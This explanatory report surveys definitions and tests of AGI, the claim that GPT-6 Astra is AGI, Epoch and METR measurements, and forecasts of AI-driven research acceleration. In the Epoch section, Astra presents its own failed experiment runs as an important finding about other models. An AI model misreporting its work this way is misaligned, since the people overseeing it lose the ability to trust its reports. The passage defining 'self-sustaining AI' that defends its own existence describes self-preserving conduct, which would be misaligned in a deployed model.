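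Fourati's method rewards developers for fixing the worst gaps. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to 30% of the available marks, its ordinary average would rise by only 3 percentage points, but his measure would rise much more. But the method has an arbitrary element of its own. When p is zero or below, a single zero would reduce the whole result to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and his choice of number affects the final score. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier reasoning test in the ARC series. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance.

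None of these choices affects whether a system counts as AGI, because a score of 100% requires full marks for every ability under any choice of weights or average. The dispute is about how to describe systems that fall short, and so about what a score like 57% means.

### Human tests for machines

A test made for people may measure something else in a machine. Someone who does well on an unfamiliar puzzle has probably reasoned it out, while a model may have seen thousands like it in training. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests. They advise graders to reword questions or use new ones. They usually treat a good result on a standard set of questions as necessary for an ability but not as proof of it. They treat Raven's matrices as a measure of a machine's ability to find abstract patterns, not of its overall intelligence.

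Some tasks, such as drawing, are not equivalent for people and machines. A person who imagines a scene may need tools and practice to draw it, while a model can compute the image directly. Hendrycks and colleagues still include drawing because they consider turning abstract ideas into new images a critical part of general intelligence. They also note that their examples are in English and reflect a particular culture.

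Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, object more broadly that tests usually set well-defined problems, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict, information is incomplete and nobody has explained the rules. Psychologists have also argued for a century over what IQ tests measure and whom they favour. Using ten scores instead of one answers only part of these criticisms, since most of the tasks behind the scores are still well defined.

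The test also leaves out physical skills, such as dexterity and touch, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of a robot's sensors and motors. This fits their definition, but even a perfect score would not show that a system could replace a plumber or a nurse.

The definition also omits the ability to act alone, which matters more for the question of control. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes this omission and adds that the definition does not specify whether answering prompts is enough. Planning is worth only 1% of the total score, and one example task is arranging a 14-day trip to three European cities. A system could therefore score 100% by responding to testers, without showing that it could pursue its own goal against opposition.

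### Above human level

The test is of very little use for measuring superintelligence because its scale stops at human level. A system that matched a capable adult and one that far surpassed every human could both score 100%. Full marks in mathematics, for example, require roughly the ability to solve school competition problems and undergraduate calculus. GPT-5 already earned the full 10% available for mathematics, so a later model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would get the same mark.

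Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately from AGI, in Bostrom's words. They also name several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complicated attacks on power grids, financial systems or defence networks. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. "Self-sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. None of these definitions requires a minimum score on the ten abilities.

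## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that people might later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. He left reporters to judge for themselves but closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

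Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim and promised 400,000 more chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

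Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". A week after the launch, the AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI or named a test that Astra had passed. Whether Brockman and Huang were right depends on the definition, and OpenAI has used several.

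### OpenAI's definitions and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a stricter standard than matching the median human, because the system has to act on its own and do better than people. Read literally, the definition includes physical work such as building and nursing, so software that can only operate a computer would be unlikely to meet it.

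Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition contains a value judgement. Which work is economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and care or ethical judgement may count for little. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives another OpenAI definition of AGI, systems that are generally smarter than humans. Johnson objects that nobody can measure this without first settling which humans, tasks and tools are involved.

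For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore have cut Microsoft off by declaring that it had achieved AGI. The $100 billion profit test, which reportedly dates from 2023, made an early declaration harder.

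The companies changed the terms again in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. By the time Astra launched, they had dropped the trigger. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had contractual force and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted by the technology writer M. G. Siegler. Brockman could therefore announce the AGI era without triggering any contractual consequences or needing a panel to verify his claim.

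### The ARC-AGI-3 score

The best-known evidence for the claim was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. The games need no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. To set a baseline, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The test measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether it finishes, because a player that understands a game quickly wastes few moves.

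*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the ARC Prize foundation, gives two results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each result used a different harness, which is the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and the input it receives with each request.

- The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Astra could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write down, and it lost the rest of its reasoning between requests.
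- The other harness used features that OpenAI provides for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that Astra could keep using its earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled with these two features switched on. For Astra, the features mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

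Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that it also made this mistake. Its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

The lower score shows how well Astra decides for itself what to remember, and ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score is a better guide to what people can do with Astra, because any developer can use the same features. Human players also keep their train of thought between moves, so a test that takes it away from a model is arguably harsher than theirs.

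In OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test and had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra also invented a compact shorthand for recording the rules and its plans.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and it had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, similarly told Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence.

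By November the test could no longer distinguish between the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. If a near-perfect score were enough for a model to count as AGI, at least three companies would have built one.

### Other proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that many of the proposed tests had not been run on Astra. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It did the same for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Other tests require a body, such as the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make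 coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Astra's scores on standard tests were uneven. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The society also included ten tasks from a December 2024 bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

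| Human ability needed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable humans | write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

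Only six of the tasks are at or below expert level, so a system has to succeed at two or more of the hardest four to reach eight. A typical novelist, lawyer or physicist would fail, which puts the standard well above the median human. The consultancy Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester also points out that Marcus helped to write the ten-ability definition of AGI, then used this list instead when he answered Huang.

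The bet allows some tailoring of a system to each task, using up to roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide and has not yet ruled on any task.

AI has probably come closest on the proofs. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Marcus and Brundage suggested a tougher standard that requires success on each of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but only for proofs that build on results already in computer-readable libraries. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, although its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Prize-worthy books and screenplays are harder to assess because human judges disagree about them.

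### Arguments that AGI is here

Months before Astra, some researchers had concluded that AGI existed. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers yes. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring human ways of thinking.

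Much of this argument's appeal comes from holding machines and people to the same standard. People credit one another with general intelligence despite weaknesses in some areas and occasional silly mistakes. Anyone who holds machines to a higher standard has to justify the difference.

One reply is that comparing language models with humans is unfair. The concept of intelligence comes from humans, and how human intelligence works is still partly unknown, whereas engineers built language models to predict text and know the principle they work on. On this view, similar behaviour is not enough to show similar intelligence. The objection matters for whether a model thinks or understands, but less for whether it is AGI, which most researchers define by what a system can do.

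Brockman's own argument emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer, often faster than a person. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while its predecessor took about 75 and succeeded less often. A system that can use ordinary software can attempt a wide range of office work without a special tool for each job.

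Forrester judged Astra by criteria it published in August 2025, which define AGI as software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, working with people and other machines, and building its own tools. Astra did well on tool-building because, in one ARC-AGI-3 set-up, it wrote its own programs for solving mazes and predicting guards' movements. Collaboration was its weakest area, and it barely passed on learning because it lost what it had learned at the end of each run.

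Forrester concluded that Astra had reached "competent AGI", the lowest of its four stages. That stage only requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the words "general" and "autonomous". Forrester's verdict follows from its criteria, but other people mean much more by AGI.

A later model made a stronger case. The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses "AGI" for AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He gave Claude Fable 5.2 a variety of difficult jobs:

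- It turned a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console on the first attempt, apparently without any public instructions to follow.
- When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a service that would alert equipment sellers to upcoming projects. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.
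- It rebuilt a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was childish.

Mollick calls the result "almost" AGI. Fable fixed the problems in minutes once he pointed them out, but it had not detected them itself. This limits how much work anyone could leave it to do alone, though Mollick admits his instructions may have been partly to blame.

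### Arguments that it is not

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". This is a fair criticism of how Nvidia and OpenAI made the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right. A few such failures would mean that Astra is not AGI if AGI has to match every human cognitive ability, but not if it only has to match people at most tasks.

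Johnson argues that AGI has no definition stable enough to settle whether a system qualifies, and that a high score on one test cannot show that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence. If she is right about the definition, nobody can establish that Astra isn't AGI either, at least until they choose a definition.

Other objections concern the evidence for Astra's abilities. The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did better on long knowledge-work tasks but worse on banking support and scientific programming. OpenAI also changed five figures in its launch announcement after publishing it. The published rate at which Astra invents facts went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI attributes variation of a few points to normal noise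 between test runs. Whatever their cause, small differences between published scores are weak evidence about whether a model is AGI.

Astra's lack of lasting memory is a more substantial problem. OpenAI's harness can preserve what Astra has worked out during a task, but only until the run ends.

### Famous proofs and ordinary work

If general intelligence were a single quantity, the mathematical results of 2026 would have settled the matter. AI has solved problems that defeated the world's best mathematicians for decades:

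- An internal OpenAI model proved a result that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Astra then put the proof into computer-checkable form.
- OpenAI's AI also solved the Yang–Mills problem, about the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked proof, whose written version has 1,147 pages, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.
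- GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, solved the cycle double cover conjecture. It states that in any network that cannot be split by cutting one link, some set of loops passes along every link exactly twice.
- A research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run, as Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

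Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills are two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. AI has gone beyond what any human had achieved in this part of mathematics.

GPT-6 Astra's results in ordinary office work are much weaker. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. It grades the models by the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

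In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have earned most of their marks on the easier requirements, so the score does not mean that AI could do 65% of the work.

A person still had to check everything. For example, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

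Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, newer versions of both leaders. These two topped Epoch's own index of AI capabilities at the time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

The result has two qualifications. First, Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch drops each task once AI masters it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look incapable. Second, Epoch hires skilled researchers and designers, and most adults would fail its tasks too, so the study compares AI with good professionals rather than the median human.

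AI probably does better at famous proofs partly because a computer can check them. A system can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and discard the ones that fail, but no program can reliably detect that a chart is cluttered or that an experiment doesn't address the question it was meant to answer. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern within Epoch's own tasks, where models did better at clearly defined work like coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

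The same difference limits what other tests of economic value can show. The Remote Labor Index gives AI real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than earlier ones. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while most jobs are not, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a digital job from start to finish.

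### Which definitions the best models meet

By December 2026, the best public models met some of the looser definitions of AGI but none of the strict ones.

| Source of the definition | Standard for AGI | Met by the best public models? |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester (stage one) | effective in a specific domain under close supervision | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues | median human at most cognitive tasks | Probably |
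| Mollick | most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost |
| ARC Prize | learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | full marks for all ten abilities | Almost certainly not |
| METR | expert at nearly all non-physical work, including projects that take months | No |
| OpenAI's Charter | better than humans at most economically valuable work | No |
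| Aguirre ("full" AGI) | top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |

The claim is hardest to judge under the median-human standard. Leading models write, program, translate and do mathematics far better than most people, and they now learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves. Their poor long-term memory does not matter under a definition that only requires "most" tasks. It is less certain that they qualify when compared with people who already have each skill, as in the older Google DeepMind scale. For example, a model may write a better legal brief than the average adult but a worse one than the average lawyer.

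Brockman's claim is therefore defensible under a modest definition of AGI, but not under the one in his own company's Charter. Epoch's results are strong evidence that Astra falls short of the Charter's standard even for work done entirely on a computer, and Astra cannot do physical work by itself.

None of these models is a superintelligence. On a few problems in mathematics, AI may already meet Google DeepMind's standard of beating tens of thousands of experts, since generations of mathematicians had failed to solve them. But DeepMind's definition and Bostrom's both require breadth, and a system that mistakes the result of its own faulty experiment for a discovery does not greatly outperform human researchers in general. Proofs of more problems, even famous ones, would not give it that breadth.

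However, Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" threshold for hacking. A system can therefore fail at an office job and still be exceptionally capable at hacking, a skill that matters for controlling human lives.

All of this applies to models that the public can use, but the companies have stronger ones. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra, and Anthropic had not released the one behind the quantum proof. The public results from these models are mostly in mathematics, where AI was already strongest, so they give outsiders little evidence of how the models would do at Epoch's tasks or at running a business for a year.

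## The milestones forecasters use between today's AI and superintelligence

A predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines AGI. Some forecasters therefore predict narrower milestones, many of which concern AI that does AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out a sequence of such milestones that ends in superintelligence.

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but thought it would probably take somewhat longer.

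### Four rungs of a ladder

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code |
| Superhuman AI researcher | a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
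| ASI | twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions describe choices that a company would make, which avoids the need for a test. But a company could value AI above its engineers while the engineers still did work that AI could not, just as it might rather lose its accountants than its electricity supply, even though electricity cannot do accounting. The AI Futures Project also describes the automated coder as AI that can do all of a project's coding, which is a stricter standard.

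A coder becomes a researcher by developing what the group calls "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Epoch's tests on its own research work showed that current models are weaker at this than at coding.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the third milestone both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The second description is close to Aguirre's "full" AGI. An insurance clerk doesn't have to be a world-class expert, so AI could take over most office jobs while top experts still beat it at their own specialities. AI might also beat experts at individual tasks but be unable to do a job that mixes those tasks with meetings, unclear instructions and years of background knowledge. Whether a forecast for this milestone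 is right could therefore depend on which description is used.

The definition of ASI requires a system to beat the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If the median professional scored 50 points on some task and the best human 80, an ASI would have to score 140. This bar is probably lower than Google DeepMind's, which requires a system to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts rather than individuals. The definition also needs a test on which a one-point difference represents the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale, and few tests meet that condition.

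### What a time horizon measures

The AI Futures Project at first relied on METR's time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

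METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agents' chance of success falls on tasks that take people longer, and uses it to find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

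The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI can work alone. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Work that can be split into separate tasks doesn't count as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still have a length of one hour each.

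Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it had been about an hour. METR had to add harder tasks to get the 27-hour figure because its older ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

That unreliability had already made one forecast seem wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her guess was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it was measured on different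 tasks.

### Extending the line to a month and a year

A simple extrapolation assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours.

- A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long. That takes about 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months, which leads to September 2027.
- A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long. That takes about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, which leads to the autumn of 2028.

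These dates depend more on how fast the time horizon doubles than on its current length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates above by only about four months. If the pace fell back to one doubling every seven months, the year-long horizon would take 43 months to reach instead of 22. The doubling time itself might be wrong if METR's strongest professionals tended to get the hardest tasks, and outsiders cannot test whether they did.

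Even a reliable date for a year-long horizon would not be a forecast of ASI, which has to surpass the best people in the world at virtually everything. The horizon measure compares AI with a competent professional who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and the AI can fail half the time. METR also tests mostly software work. METR (2026) reported that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

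Another gap is between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both jobs matter for automating research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running and which arguments are sound.

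METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that many people who share METR's chart take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, an inference METR rejects.

The AI Futures Project has its own difficulty with the measure, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one year, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August the group doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough.

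### Measuring how much AI speeds up coding

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used their preferred measure, coding "uplift". An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift would reach 2 in August 2026 and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. He assumed that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

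The first number is the weakest. METR's own study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may overrate their own tools, gave estimates averaging 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4.

Each author then combined several methods with his own judgement. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. They also concluded that the world was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario.

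### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Less than three months later, the group decided that progress was ahead of the scenario, mainly because of one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

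Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

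When METR included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to tests. The choice of which models to include matters because a factor of 1.4 would be far less surprising.

Some of the acceleration may not have been caused by AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take the AI-caused factor to be 1.7. Two simple calculations give similar results. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives a factor of 1.72. If speed-ups are instead treated as multiplicative, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

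The 80% figure is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. By METR's account, Anthropic had a fast-improving research tool but not yet a superhuman AI researcher.

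### How much faster the researchers must be working

A doubling of progress would imply a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the result:

1. Progress in capabilities comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
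2. Better algorithms need both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, researchers have to speed up by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, it may have reached about ten.

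She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which agrees with her estimate, but these reports have the same bias as the earlier survey.

The argument also calls for caution about the claim that AI has doubled progress. If a tenfold speed-up seems implausible, then either the doubling is overstated or something other than AI produced more of it. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, argues that faster coding helps much less when other work is the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double output, so AI would have to speed up thinking, reading and planning too.

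Before METR's report, Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted that the jump in results in early 2026 meant a feedback loop had begun. One alternative explanation was a bigger model, since Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. METR's judgement deserves more weight than his on this point because it had months more data and access to information inside the company, although the public cannot see its reasons.

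### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project had not expected AI to cause a speed-up anywhere near a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
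|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | some time in 2027 |
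| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method, the easiest to follow, assumes that AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further help from automation, until it reaches the required level. It gives two dates, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

The last method uses the group's model to produce many possible futures from different assumptions, and keeps only those with an AI-caused speed-up in progress of 1.7 by November 2026. These futures reach the milestone early partly because AI already has better research taste in them, about equal to a median human researcher's, and partly because automation speeds up later progress. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later.

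The six methods mostly point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share much of their data. Several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's employees said about their own work. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating loop, which critics dispute. The February date comes from the tail of a model that had just failed for reasons the authors had not worked out. They write that they published quickly because of the urgency, and that errors were possible but unlikely to change the main conclusions.

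All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow development. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Once AI becomes a superhuman researcher, the pace of further progress depends on whether the loop of AI improving AI speeds up or slows down. In the AI Futures Project's model, a fast explosion usually requires each doubling of ability to take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes ten months. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the last, any number of doublings will take less than 50 months in total, so ability rises faster and faster until it reaches some physical limit. If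 each takes 10% longer than the last, the fifth takes almost 15 months and progress slows down.

The outcome therefore depends on small differences in the strength of two opposing effects. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, while better research taste gets more out of every experiment. Depending on which effect is stronger, the group's simulations range from ASI within months of a superhuman researcher to an explosion that stalls until more computing power is available. In December 2025 Lifland, who took the explosion seriously, still gave only a 30% chance that ASI would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three.

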